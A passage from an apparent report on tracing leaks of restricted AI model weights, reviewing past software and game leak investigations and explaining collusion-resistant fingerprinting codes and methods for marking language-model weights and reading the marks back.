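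Outsiders found a better clue within hours. Early on February 13, bladi (2004), in *Windows2000 who relase the code?*, reported on a security mailing list that the leaked files included a *core dump*, a copy of a program's memory that the operating system saves when the program crashes. The dump came from a text editor that crashed while somebody was editing a Windows file. It included the computer's name, "voltaire", a login name, the folder in use and a reply address at mainsoft.com.

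Mainsoft had held a license for the source code since 1994, according to Directions on Microsoft (2004). It used the code in MainWin, a product for turning Windows applications into Unix ones.

The rest of the files fitted this explanation. eWeek carried a BetaNews report that the 30,915 leaked Windows 2000 files were a subset of the source code that Microsoft had licensed to Mainsoft for its MainWin product. References to MainWin also appeared throughout the files. A forger could have planted a crash file to frame Mainsoft, but would also have needed to know which files the company held and where its product's name belonged. Together, these traces are much stronger evidence than the crash file alone.

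According to the public accounts, accidental traces rather than a planted mark narrowed the source from half a million people to one company, but they could not identify who copied the files. The Register's *MS partner fingered in Windows code leak, Linux box implicated* reported that the computer had probably belonged to Mainsoft's technology director, but that shows only whose editor crashed. The crash file was dated August 3, 2001, two and a half years before the leak. If the date is right, the copy left the machine after that day, and anyone with access to the computer or a backup in those years could have taken it.

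The traces also covered only one of the two sets of leaked code. The crash file was in a folder named after Windows 2000, and *Source code leak linked to Microsoft partner* (Fontana, 2004) described the NT code as a separate set of more than 27,000 files. Mainsoft's name in the Windows 2000 code is therefore little evidence of where the NT code came from.

Leaks of restricted weights will probably contain fewer accidents of this kind. A stray crash file can go unnoticed among the tens of thousands of files in a source code archive, whereas a leaker of weights may post only a few large files. Any traces in the original folder are also easily lost if the first person to convert the weights to another format uploads only the result.

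### When every partner has the same information

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products so they can prepare protection for their customers. Like restricted weights, the information is valuable to attackers and goes only to chosen partners under an agreement.

In March 2012, Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in the part of Windows that lets people control a computer remotely. Two days later, it learned of public code that used the flaw to crash a computer. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) that details of the code "appear to match" information it had given its MAPP partners.

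This accidental trace narrowed the source to a group but could not single out one partner if all of them had received the same details. The information had also existed elsewhere, because Luigi Auriemma, who discovered the flaw, had reported it through a separate organization, the Zero Day Initiative. According to a Threatpost article that Vulners republished, Auriemma suspected either a MAPP partner or somebody inside Microsoft.

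Two months later, Microsoft removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, from the program for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* reported that Microsoft would not explain how it had identified the company or what exactly the company had done. The evidence could have been a planted difference, an email or an admission, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable the identification was.

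The same program came under suspicion in 2025, after hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) reports that the attacks hit dozens of government agencies and corporations. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*, attackers began probing servers on July 7, hours after some MAPP partners received details of the flaws.

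The timing is suggestive but weak evidence of a leak. Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher at the company Viettel, had demonstrated the main flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, so people outside MAPP had known about it for weeks. The attackers might have found it themselves. Even if the notice did leak, its date could not show which of the partners notified that day had leaked it.

Microsoft did not name a partner this time. *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) reported that it instead limited access for companies in countries where they must report flaws to the government, including China. According to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025), these companies now get general written descriptions instead of working exploit code. The restriction applies to them whether or not they leaked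 anything.

If Microsoft had arranged the sample code a little differently for each partner company, code copied into an attack might have shown which version the attackers had. The differences would not have appeared in new code that an attacker wrote from the description. Weights are easier to mark in this respect because nobody can recreate a model's billions of numbers from a description.

### Email records and the Windows 8 leak

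In 2012, Alex Kibkalo, a Microsoft software architect in Lebanon, sent unreleased Windows 8 files to a blogger in France. *Ex-Microsoft worker accused of trade-secret leaks* (2014) reported that prosecutors also accused Kibkalo of leaking a development kit for Microsoft's activation server. Activation checks that a copy of the software has a valid license, so the kit could have helped pirates.

The blogger was known for posting screenshots of unreleased versions of Windows and, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Microsoft Employee Charged With Leaking Trade Secrets To Blogger*, falsely claimed to be from Quebec to hide their identity. The public account of the investigation begins in September 2012, when someone outside Microsoft contacted Steven Sinofsky, the head of Windows, about what seemed to be proprietary code that the blogger had sent them, according to court papers described in Business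 Insider's *Former Microsoft Windows Chief Could Be Huge Witness In Criminal Case*.

Microsoft's investigators then searched the blogger's account on Hotmail, the company's email service, and found a message from Kibkalo. Kibkalo admitted the leak to them. SecurityWeek reported that he had uploaded the files to SkyDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, before passing them on.

In this case the records identified a person, which the Windows 2000 traces and the MAPP match had not done. The email linked one sender to one recipient, and the admission confirmed the link. A planted mark would probably have helped less if many employees could copy the same internal build.

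The method depended on unusual luck, because both the leaker and the blogger had used Microsoft's services. IAPP's *Microsoft caught secret leaker by reading e-mails* noted that the company had read the blogger's emails and instant messages without a court order. This was legal but drew heavy criticism, and Microsoft promised new privacy protections for customers. An AI developer whose leaker used another company's email would normally have to go through the courts or the police to get the messages.

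FBI agents arrested Kibkalo near Seattle in March 2014. According to *Former Microsoft employee jailed for Windows 8 leak* (Hing, 2014), he faced up to ten years in prison but received three months and a $100 fine after making a deal with prosecutors.

### Unreleased games

Game developers, like AI developers with early-access customers, risk leaks before release because hardware makers, testers and journalists need working copies. In November 2002, a test build of *Doom III* spread online months before the game was due. CNN/Money (2002) identified it as the three-level demo that the developer, id Software, had shown at a trade fair that year. This narrowed the search to people who had held a copy of the demo.

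John Carmack, id's technical director, wrote that the leak would affect "how we deal with some companies in the future". Suspicion soon fell on ATI, a graphics card maker. ATI told the news site The Inquirer that it could not rule out being the source and had opened an internal investigation, according to Neowin's *Doom III*. ATI's spokeswoman thought other partners should investigate too.

People also talked about a watermark in the build. But Neowin's *Who Leaked Doom III?* quoted a reader of The Inquirer who pointed out that the only evidence against ATI was a chat log, which the French website that published it had since removed. The log's apparent author used an id employee's nickname, which anyone could have typed. Carmack's remark suggests that id suspected a particular company, but id published no evidence, from a watermark or anything else, that confirmed the suspicion. CNN/Money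 reported that nobody had formally accused any company or person.

Commercial systems for marking unreleased games have since become more sophisticated. Irdeto's *Forensic Game Watermarking* advertises TraceMark, which overlays a mark unique to each user on the game's picture. The publisher uploads leaked footage to a website that reads the mark. PC Gamer's *Denuvo's new feature can invisibly watermark your game footage* reported that publishers can make the mark visible or invisible.

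This mark is designed to trace recordings of the game. It resembles a watermark in a model's text more than one in its weights, because it appears in the program's output. Someone with the game files might be able to disable the code that draws it, just as the pirates of Cobalt Strike overwrote the license number. Irdeto's example of a successful deployment is an unnamed publisher preparing a launch, and the company describes the benefits without naming a leaker the system caught.

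### Which evidence decided each case

| Case | Evidence that decided it | How far it led in public |
|---|---|---|
| Hornet's audio software | Planted mark | Person, by the company's own account |
| Cobalt Strike | Planted mark, which pirates overwrote or copied | Neither |
| Windows source code, 2004 | Accidental traces | Company |
| MAPP, 2012 | Undisclosed; an accidental trace had pointed to the group | Company |
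| MAPP, 2025 | Records of timing, inconclusive | Neither |
| Windows 8 files, 2012 to 2014 | Email records, after a tip | Person |
| *Doom III*, 2002 | None made public | Neither |

The table cannot show how often each method works, because companies choose which traces to publicize. A company may announce that it caught a leaker to warn others, or to promote marking tools it sells. It has little reason to announce that a mark failed, since that would tell customers their copies are hard to trace and tell pirates what to delete. Leaks with no accidental trace in their files also attract less attention than a leak that contains a partner's email address.

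Selective publication can make tracing look much more successful than it is. Suppose companies attempt 100 traces and 20 succeed. If they publish half of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures, the public hears of ten successes and four failures, which gives an apparent success rate of 71% instead of the true 20%.

Cobalt Strike is an exception because outsiders could count how many of its marks pirates had changed. Its beacons were on servers that anyone could contact, so researchers could read thousands of marks without the maker's permission. Marks in restricted weights would be much harder to audit this way because the developer keeps both the codebook and the reading method secret. Unless developers report their failed traces, outsiders will mostly see the successful ones.

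## Giving each recipient a different code

Cobalt Strike's license number was easy to defeat because it sat in one place, where pirates could overwrite it. Model weights have room for a longer code, spread over many places in the file. Before writing a code into any copy, the developer has to decide what each code will stand for.

### One code per company, site, delivery or person

A match can identify only the recipient to whom the developer assigned the code. For the same reason, the mark on the leaked *Creed* screener pointed to a talent agency's client and not to the agency.

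| One code for each | A match identifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Company | An organization, but not which office or supplier | Few files to prepare, but a vague answer |
| Site | One server room or data center | The developer must prepare a file for every site |
| Delivery | One shipment and its date | One recipient may hold several different copies |
| Person | One named individual | Everyone needs a separate copy, often hundreds of gigabytes |

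Giving each recipient a different copy can take little computing time. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, train a set of small add-on modules once, then build each recipient's copy by adding a different selection of modules to the original weights. Training took 1.3 hours for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.1 hours for one with 16 billion. Making each copy on a desktop computer then took 0.6 seconds for the smaller model and 3.2 seconds for the larger. The developer does not have to store the copies, since it can rebuild any of them from the original weights and its records.

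Site codes are harder to manage. To tell apart 12 customers served by one cloud host, the developer must either send the host 12 files or give it the marking tool. Anyone with that tool and the codebook could make a copy that implicates any customer they chose.

Codes for individual people suit outside testers who download a model to their own machines. When a server loads one copy for everybody, the developer has to rely on access logs instead.

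If a ministry receives one file in March and a replacement in June, giving each file its own code lets the developer tell which one leaked. But someone at the ministry can then compare the two files to look for the marks. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) warn in *BlackCATT* that a dishonest participant could get the same advantage by posing as two recipients. The developer can limit the damage from repeat deliveries by splitting the code in two. One part identifies the ministry and is the same in both files, so comparing them reveals only the part that identifies the delivery.

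### How a short code names billions of copies

The developer writes each symbol of a codeword at its own *position* in the model. With *k* positions and *q* possible symbols at each, there are *q*ᵏ codewords, because each added position multiplies the number by *q*. With four symbols, one position gives 4 codewords, two give 16 and three give 64. The 20 film shots that a studio could either enlarge or leave alone were a code with *k* = 20 and *q* = 2.

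Liu and colleagues normally use 16 positions and four symbols, which gives 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, codewords. This takes only 64 modules, one for each symbol at each position, and each copy contains 16 of them.

Seven positions would be enough to give each of 10,000 recipients a unique codeword, since 4⁷ is 16,384. But about 61% of the possible codewords would then be in use, so a single misread symbol would point to the wrong recipient about six times in ten. With 16 positions, only about one possible codeword in 430,000 is in use, so a misread codeword will almost always match no recipient.

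The codebook should record each copy's delivery date and file checksum as well as the recipient's name and codeword. The date lets the developer rule out recipients whose copies it issued after the leak, and the checksum helps confirm later that the recipient got the file the codebook describes. The developer's own working copies need codes too. Otherwise an unmarked leak could have come from either a staff member who took the file or a customer who removed the mark.

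Codewords should also be random, because consecutive numbers are alike at most positions. Recipients 1,000 and 1,001 might differ by a single symbol.

### Why unique names fail when recipients compare copies

Two recipients can subtract one file from the other, number by number. Suppose each position occupies its own part of the file, and the recipients hold these codewords:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
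|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Second recipient | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference visible? | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The files are identical at positions 1 and 4, so the recipients can't find the marks there and leave them alone. At the other six positions the files differ, so the recipients can find the marks and keep either version, average the two or scramble the numbers. Researchers call this *collusion* and call the recipients who take part a *coalition*.

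Unique codewords don't protect against recipients who combine their copies, and can even incriminate an innocent recipient. Suppose a developer gives four customers the codewords 00, 01, 10 and 11. The codewords 00 and 11 differ at both positions, so the customers who hold them can build a copy marked 01, which points to a customer who had no part in the leak.

A longer code helps because the coalition cannot see the positions where its members' copies match. Suppose the developer picks each symbol at random from four equally likely options, and two leakers scramble every position where their copies differ. The developer can then use only the positions where the copies match.

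With 16 positions, two recipients agree on about four. An innocent recipient matches all four with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. If two of 50 recipients are leakers, an average of 0.19 of the 48 innocent ones fit the evidence, so the developer will probably be left with only the two leakers. Among 10,000 recipients, about 39 innocent ones fit as well. With 32 positions, two recipients agree on about eight, and an average of only about 0.15 innocent recipients fit, even among 10,000.

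These figures are for a typical pair. Some pairs agree on fewer positions, and about one pair in a hundred agrees on none of the 16, in which case every recipient fits. The averages over all pairs are much higher.

| Positions and recipients | Innocents who fit, typical pair | Innocents who fit, average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 positions, 50 recipients | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 16 positions, 10,000 recipients | 39 | 361 |
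| 32 positions, 10,000 recipients | 0.15 | 13 |

The developer can't choose which recipients will collude, so it should plan for the unlucky pairs as well.

Scrambling every position where their copies differ is close to the best the leakers can do. If they average their copies instead, each differing position keeps both symbols at half strength. Where the developer can read both, an innocent recipient fits only by holding one of the two, which happens half the time. If two leakers' copies agree on 4 positions and differ on 12, an innocent recipient fits all 16 with probability (1/4)⁴ × (1/2)¹², or about one in a million. Among 10,000 recipients, an average of about 0.01 innocent recipients would fit, compared with 39 if the leakers scrambled the differences.

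### From pay television to Tardos codes

The study of this problem began with broadcasting. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) proposed ways to find the source of a leak when many parties receive the same sensitive data. In such a scheme, each subscriber to a pay-television channel gets a different set of decryption keys, so keys that are sold can be traced to the subscriber who sold them. The scheme cannot trace someone who records the unlocked program and shares the recording. A leaked weight file is like that recording, so a developer needs to mark the weights themselves.

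Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, studied marks that differ between recipients' copies of software, documents, music and video. They pointed out that users can find the marks by comparing copies, then alter them to hide who they are. According to *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010), they also proved that no fixed two-symbol code can trace such a group without any risk of error.

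Suppose three recipients hold the codes 001, 010 and 100, and a leaked copy reads 000. The first two could have made it together, because both have 0 at the first position and they can choose 0 at the other two, where their codes differ. Either of the other pairs could also have made it, so whichever recipient the developer names, the other two could have done it alone. The same problem arises with any three codes made of two symbols if the leaked copy has the majority symbol at each position.

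The developer therefore has to use secret randomness and accept a small chance of error. Boneh and Shaw built the first codes that could make this chance as small as the developer liked, but the codes were long. In 2003 Gábor Tardos shortened them greatly in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes*. The length of a Tardos code is proportional to *c*² log(*n*/*ε*), where *c* is the number of colluders, *n* the number of recipients and *ε* the error probability the developer will tolerate. The Boneh–Shaw codes were roughly the square of that length.

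The number of colluders affects code length far more than the number of recipients does. Going from two colluders to four makes a Tardos code four times as long, while going from 100 recipients to 10,000, with a tolerated error of one in a million, adds only about 25%. *Towards joint decoding of binary Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2011) notes that no code can improve on this rate of growth, so later work could reduce only the constant factor.

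Better ways of reading the code can also make a shorter code sufficient. Laarhoven (2014), in *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing*, derived scoring methods that reach the theoretical limit for many kinds of collusion as coalitions grow large. Scoring recipients in groups allows a shorter code than scoring each one separately, but it is slower because there are so many groups to score. With 10,000 recipients, there are about 50 million pairs alone.

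### How a Tardos code works

Tardos's main idea was to make some symbols rare and others common, and to vary this secretly from one position to the next. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues describe a version that allows more than two symbols:

1. For each position, the developer draws a secret set of probabilities, one for each symbol. Many of these sets are deliberately lopsided. At one position, 70% of recipients might get symbol 0 and only 5% symbol 3.
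2. For each recipient, the developer draws a symbol at every position using those probabilities, and records the result in the codebook. New recipients can join at any time without changes to earlier copies.
3. When a copy leaks, the developer reads the symbol at each position and looks up its probability, *p*.
4. Every recipient gets a score for that position. Recipients who hold the same symbol gain √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and everyone else loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
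5. The developer adds up the scores and accuses only recipients whose total passes a threshold set in advance.

A recipient's score rises more for sharing a rare symbol with the leaked copy than for sharing a common one. If one recipient in ten holds the symbol, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. If nine in ten hold it, a match adds a third of a point and a mismatch subtracts 3. In both cases, an innocent recipient's gains and losses cancel out on average, because 0.1 × 3 equals 0.9 × 1/3.

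The probabilities have to stay secret. A coalition that knew them could choose the most probable of its members' symbols at each position of the leaked copy, and matching those symbols would be weak evidence against the members.

The scoring also explains why the code length grows with the square of the coalition's size. At each position the coalition has to leave a symbol that at least one member holds, so its combined score tends to rise steadily. With *c* members, the average member's score rises only 1/*c* as fast. An innocent recipient's score drifts at random, and after *m* positions it is typically about √*m* away from zero. The colluders stand out once *m*/*c* is several times larger than √*m*, so *m* must grow as *c*².

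Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues used 250 positions and limited the chance of accusing any given innocent recipient to one in a million. With 10,000 recipients, the chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient is therefore at most 1%. In their tests with ten symbols, the formula gives a threshold of about 141 points, while an innocent recipient's score typically stays within about 16 points of zero. The threshold does not depend on the number of colluders, which the developer rarely knows.

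All of this depends on the *marking assumption*, that a pooled copy has one of the colluders' symbols at every position. This is nearly guaranteed for film, since each shot has to come from one of their copies. It is less certain for neural networks, because averaging two copies can produce a model that responds like neither.

### Pooling the answers of several models

Colluders can run several copies side by side without merging their files, send each question to all of them and choose which answer to pass on.

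*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase et al., 2025) describes a way to give each copy its own code. The developer pairs secret prompts with unusual but sensible responses, then decides independently, with the same probability each time, whether to train each copy on each pair. The pairs a copy learns form its code. To trace a service that runs on a leaked copy, the developer sends it all the prompts. Each time the service gives the secret response, every copy trained on that prompt gains one point. The copy with the highest score is the suspect.

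The researchers tested the method with 2,048 copies in circulation and a coalition that pooled three of them. They assigned each prompt to each copy with probability 0.243. The coalition could give the majority answer, give the minority answer, refuse whenever its copies disagreed, or follow the best strategy the researchers could derive. With more than 2,048 prompts, about 500 of them assigned to each copy, the method found a member of the coalition almost every time.

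For example, suppose three colluders refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree. Of the 2,048 prompts, about 29 are in all three copies by chance (2,048 × 0.243³). The copies agree on these, so the colluders answer them, and each of their copies scores about 29. An innocent copy holds about seven of the same prompts, and it is very unlikely that any of the other 2,045 copies scores close to 29.

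The number of prompts this method needs grows quickly with the size of the coalition. Nasery and colleagues proved that a number of prompts proportional to 2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹ is enough to catch a member of a coalition of size *K*. By that formula, four colluders require about 25 times as many prompts as three, and five require about 770 times as many as three. A Tardos code would need to be less than three times as long for five colluders as for three.

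The difference arises because Tardos assumed that colluders must show one of their symbols at every position, whereas Nasery and colleagues let them refuse to answer unless all their copies agree. Only prompts that every colluder holds are then certain to count, and these become rare as the coalition grows. If the number of prompts actually needed grew as fast as the formula, five colluders would force the developer to put roughly 158,000 in each copy. Nasery and colleagues embedded no more than 24,576 in a model with 8 billion parameters.

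A commercial service that queries *K* copies for every answer pays *K* times as much per answer, so it is reasonable to consider large coalitions of this kind unlikely. But colluders who average their weights pay almost nothing extra, because they end up with a single file that costs the same to run as any other copy.

### Averaging the weights

Averaging copies can seriously damage marks that the developer reads by sending prompts. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues gave each of 20 participants a differently marked copy of a small image classifier that the group was training together. When the researchers averaged two copies, the resulting model classified ordinary images about as well as before, but most of the marks stopped working.

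Their remedy, BlackCATT, trains a mark into each copy while simulating averaging that copy with each of several others. It adjusts the weights so that each average still gives one of the two recipients' secret answers. In 100 random trials for each model and coalition size, BlackCATT traced every pair of colluders. It also traced every group of five with one classifier, but missed 54% of them with another. When the colluders also set some of the merged model's weights to zero and trained it further, detection remained likely only up to three or four colluders, depending on the test.

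These were small image models, so the figures may not carry over to language models. In the same experiments, the method sometimes falsely accused particular participants when the secret probabilities were drawn in one of the ways tested. This happened when colluders had removed most of the mark and the classifier had gone back to its natural answers, some of which presumably matched an innocent participant's code. The Tardos threshold's one-in-a-million guarantee holds only if an unmarked model's answers are unrelated to anyone's code.

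Liu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reading the weights directly. Their method subtracts the original model from the leaked file and estimates how strongly each module is present. In a single recipient's copy, every module has a strength close to one or close to zero. In an average of five copies, a module that two of the five recipients hold has a strength of 0.4. The developer can therefore tell how many colluders hold each symbol, whereas Tardos codes are designed for a developer with less information.

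The tests covered coalitions of 2 to 100 recipients whose copies were averaged equally. In the table, the first number is the size of the largest coalition for which the method identified every member in every trial. The second is the size of the largest for which it identified at least one member in every trial.

| Code | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 5 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
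| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 20 / 30 | 8 / 8 | 5 / 5 |
| 32 positions, 4 symbols | 64 / 100 | 16 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 8 positions, 16 symbols | 64 / 100 | 20 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 64 / 100 | 50 / 64 | 20 / 20 |

The largest figure is a weak test, because a coalition of 100 among 100 recipients includes everybody, so any name would be correct. The column for 10,000 recipients is a better test. With 16 positions and four symbols, the method still traced coalitions of five. This result is far better than the earlier example with 39 innocent suspects, because these colluders averaged their differing positions and did not manage to scramble them.

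The tests covered only equal averages of unaltered copies, with the developer reading the weights. Colluders could mix their copies unequally, but Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues expected this to leave one member more exposed. Liu and colleagues suggest, citing earlier work, that identifying one participant is enough to hold the whole coalition accountable. The mark gives no evidence against members it doesn't identify, so the developer would need a confession or other records to hold them accountable.

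A code can give every recipient a unique codeword and still fail against two colluders, as the zeros in the table show. Eight positions with four symbols provide 65,536 codewords, more than enough for 10,000 recipients. But to identify two colluders, the developer has to distinguish about 50 million possible pairs. At each position, the average of two copies shows either one symbol or an equal mixture of two, which makes ten possibilities. Eight positions therefore give 10⁸, or 100 million, patterns. Even if the pairs were spread evenly at random over these patterns, about 40% of the pairs would share a pattern with another pair.

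Two groups of recipients can sometimes average their copies and produce the same result, and then no decoding method can tell the groups apart. Suppose one pair holds the codes 00 and 11 and another holds 01 and 10. Each pair's average is an equal mix of 0 and 1 at both positions, so the two leaked files would be identical. Liu and colleagues have the developer abstain when the evidence is ambiguous. Naming one person is safe only if every group that fits the evidence includes that person. If the evidence fits either recipients 12 and 40 or recipients 12 and 77, the developer can name recipient 12. If it fits either 12 and 40 or 55 and 77, the developer can't name anyone.

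Liu and colleagues advise developers to use more modules as the number of recipients grows. But copies already handed out keep their old codewords, so a developer has to choose a codeword length that suits the total number of copies it expects to issue. A developer that starts with one code for each of 50 companies and later gives each delivery its own code could need longer codewords, even if the model stays the same.

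## Writing a recipient's code into a model and reading it back

To write a codeword into a copy, the developer must change something in the file for each symbol without making the model noticeably worse. This is possible because a large model has more weights than it needs, and many slightly different sets of weights work about equally well. According to the survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), the first scheme for marking a neural network's weights came from *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which added a term to the training objective to pull the weights toward a chosen pattern.

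The developer also has to plan how to read the code back, because a leak does not always expose the model file. *Weight reading* recovers a mark from the file. *Query reading* recovers it by sending secret prompts to a running model, such as one behind a website. *Text reading* looks for a watermark in ordinary text the model has written.

### Reordering the weights

A developer can swap some of a model's weights without changing what the model computes. *Neurons* are units inside a layer that each produce one number and pass it on. Suppose neuron A produces 5, which the next layer multiplies by 2, and neuron B produces 3, which the next layer multiplies by 4. The total is 5 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 22. If the developer swaps A and B in the file, along with the weights that multiply their outputs, the total is 3 × 4 + 5 × 2, which is still 22.

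A developer can therefore give every recipient the same model with its parts in a different order. Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a recipient mark this way in *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*. They reorder neurons, *attention heads* (parallel units that work out which earlier words matter for the next one) and the columns of the table that turns each word fragment into a list of numbers. Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about 1 billion parameters, has 16 blocks of layers. Each block has two places to reorder, and the table adds one more, for a total of 33 *slots*.

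Marking a copy of this model takes four steps:

1. The developer gives the recipient an identifier, which is one of 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible values.
2. A Reed–Solomon code, a standard method for protecting data against errors, turns the identifier into 33 symbols. With the settings for this model, each symbol is the identifier multiplied by a different secret number, in a special arithmetic whose results always stay within the 16.8 million values.
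3. The developer converts each symbol into an order for one slot. It uses only orders that move every item. Three neurons, for example, have six possible orders, but only 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 leave none of them in its original place.
4. The developer rearranges the weights in each slot and adjusts the neighboring weights to match.

Step 3 guards against recipients who compare copies. If some neurons stayed in place in every copy, the recipients could work out part of the original order.

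The developer also uses only orders that differ widely from one another. If somebody scrambles a slot at random, the chance that the result is another valid order is below 1 in 10,000, so the developer can usually tell which slots are damaged and ignore them. In Llama 3.2 1B, the developer can recover the identifier even if 32 of the 33 slots are damaged, as long as it knows which ones. If it doesn't know, it can still recover the identifier with up to 16 damaged slots.

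To read the mark, the developer matches each column of weights in the leaked file to the most similar column in the original. Suppose the original columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, 5), and the leaked ones are (5.1, 4.9), (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The numbers have changed a little, but the order is clearly 3-1-2. With thousands of columns, a matching algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. Luan and colleagues proved that this pairing is correct if every column has moved less than half the distance between the two closest original columns.

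The method requires no training. With 25 processor cores and one graphics chip, marking took 1.4 seconds for the 1-billion-parameter model and 16.1 seconds for one with 13 billion, while reading took 6.7 and 129 seconds. Reading was slowest for Gemma 7B, at 228 seconds, because the computer ran short of memory and had to process the slots one at a time. Reading time does not grow with the number of recipients, whereas an earlier method compared the leaked copy with every order the developer had issued.

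Reordering a model would leave its answers unchanged if computers added exactly, but they round after each addition, so the answers can change slightly. For example, if a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100, because each addition rounds to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Luan and colleagues measured this effect with *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts real text, where lower is better. Perplexity rose by at most 0.001 across six models. The model's top choice for the next text fragment changed in 0.13% of cases for Llama 2 7B, about 1% to 1.5% for four others and 7.68% for Gemma 7B. Because perplexity barely rose, most of these changes were probably between two fragments that the model rated almost equally likely.

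The reordered model behaves like the original, so the developer cannot read the code by sending prompts and needs both the leaked file and the original. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes another mark that is read from the weights. The method gives each user a unique key without retraining the model, and it calculates the mark from combinations of weights that stay relatively stable when somebody alters the file.

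### Adding small updates

Liu and colleagues developed add-on modules that let a developer make each copy in seconds. The marks they use also affect the model's behavior, so the developer can read them either from the file or by querying the model.

Each module is a small update to the model's weights. Storing a full update to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights would take about 16.8 million numbers. The developer instead stores two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product is a full-size update. With the thickness of 16 that Liu and colleagues used, *B* and *A* together would have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the full table.

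To make the copy for recipient *u*, the developer adds the updates for that recipient's codeword, one for each position, to the original weights *W*:

*W*ᵤ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) × (*B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + … + *B*ₖ*A*ₖ)

*B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ is the update for the recipient's symbol at position *i*, *k* is the number of positions, and *α*/*r* is a fixed scale, which was 32/16 = 2 in the tests. A recipient whose codeword begins 3, 1, 0 gets the updates for symbol 3 at position 1, symbol 1 at position 2, symbol 0 at position 3, and so on. The resulting model has the same file size as the original and runs at the same speed.

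#### What the updates do

The method is for *mixture-of-experts* models, in which some layers contain many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each word fragment. OLMoE, one of the models tested, has 64 experts in each of these layers and uses eight for each fragment.

Each position in the codeword has its own *trigger*, a secret string of rare punctuation or invented words that the developer puts at the start of a prompt. Each position also has four experts, one for each symbol. When a prompt begins with the trigger for position 5, for example, the update for that position steers the router toward the expert that stands for the recipient's symbol. The developer avoids experts that the original model uses often, since ordinary prompts would activate them too.

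Training balances four aims. The trigger should activate the right expert, and the experts for the other three symbols should stay inactive. The model should respond to ordinary prompts as the original does, and no update should respond to another position's trigger.

Updates that work alone can interfere with one another when a copy contains 16 of them. In every second training step, the developer therefore combines the update with randomly chosen updates for the other positions and trains them together. Liu and colleagues could read the full codeword in all 50 copies of OLMoE with this joint training, but in only 25 without it.

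The number of experts limits the length of a codeword. In OLMoE, Liu and colleagues used four layers and set aside the 16 most popular experts in each, leaving 48 experts per layer. Each position uses four experts, so a layer has room for 12 positions and the model for 48 positions. With 16 symbols, each position needs 16 experts, and the model has room for only 12.

#### Reading the code from the file

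The developer reads the code back by subtracting the original weights from the leaked ones. Suppose three original weights are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.70, and the leaked ones are 0.52, 0.20 and 0.71, so the difference is (0.02, 0, 0.01). If the developer's stored updates are (0.02, 0, 0.01) and (0, 0.03, −0.01), the leaked copy contains the first update but not the second.

A real model has 64 updates that overlap across many weights, so the developer uses linear regression. Somebody may have reordered or rescaled the weights, so the developer first lines up the leaked file with the original. The regression then finds a coefficient, *β*, for each update so that the sum of the updates, each multiplied by its coefficient, is as close as possible to the difference between the two files. In the tests, the coefficients were above 0.9998 for updates that were present and about 0.0001 for the rest.

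The file also allows a second check, in which the developer runs the leaked model on prompts with each trigger (24 per position in the tests) and records which experts the router selects. The developer also runs the same prompts through the original model to see how often those experts would have become active anyway.

Both methods recovered every symbol in 50 copies of each of five models with 7 billion to 31 billion parameters. They also identified the right recipient every time from among 10,000 with assigned codewords. The regression result is expected for unaltered copies, because the developer is only undoing its own addition. The result from the experts is more impressive because it depends on 16 updates working together without interfering.

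#### Reading the code without the file

When a service runs on a leaked copy, the developer can see its answers but not its weights or experts. Liu and colleagues use the fact that a change of experts also changes the model's answers slightly. The developer sends prompts containing the triggers, then finds the codeword that would make the answers it received most likely.

To test one codeword, the developer builds a copy that contains it and calculates how likely that copy would be to give the service's answers. There are 4.3 billion possible codewords, too many to test them all. The developer starts with the symbol that scores best on its own at each position. It then goes through the positions one at a time, trying all four symbols while keeping the other 15 fixed, and repeats until no symbol changes. One pass through the 16 positions takes 64 tests.

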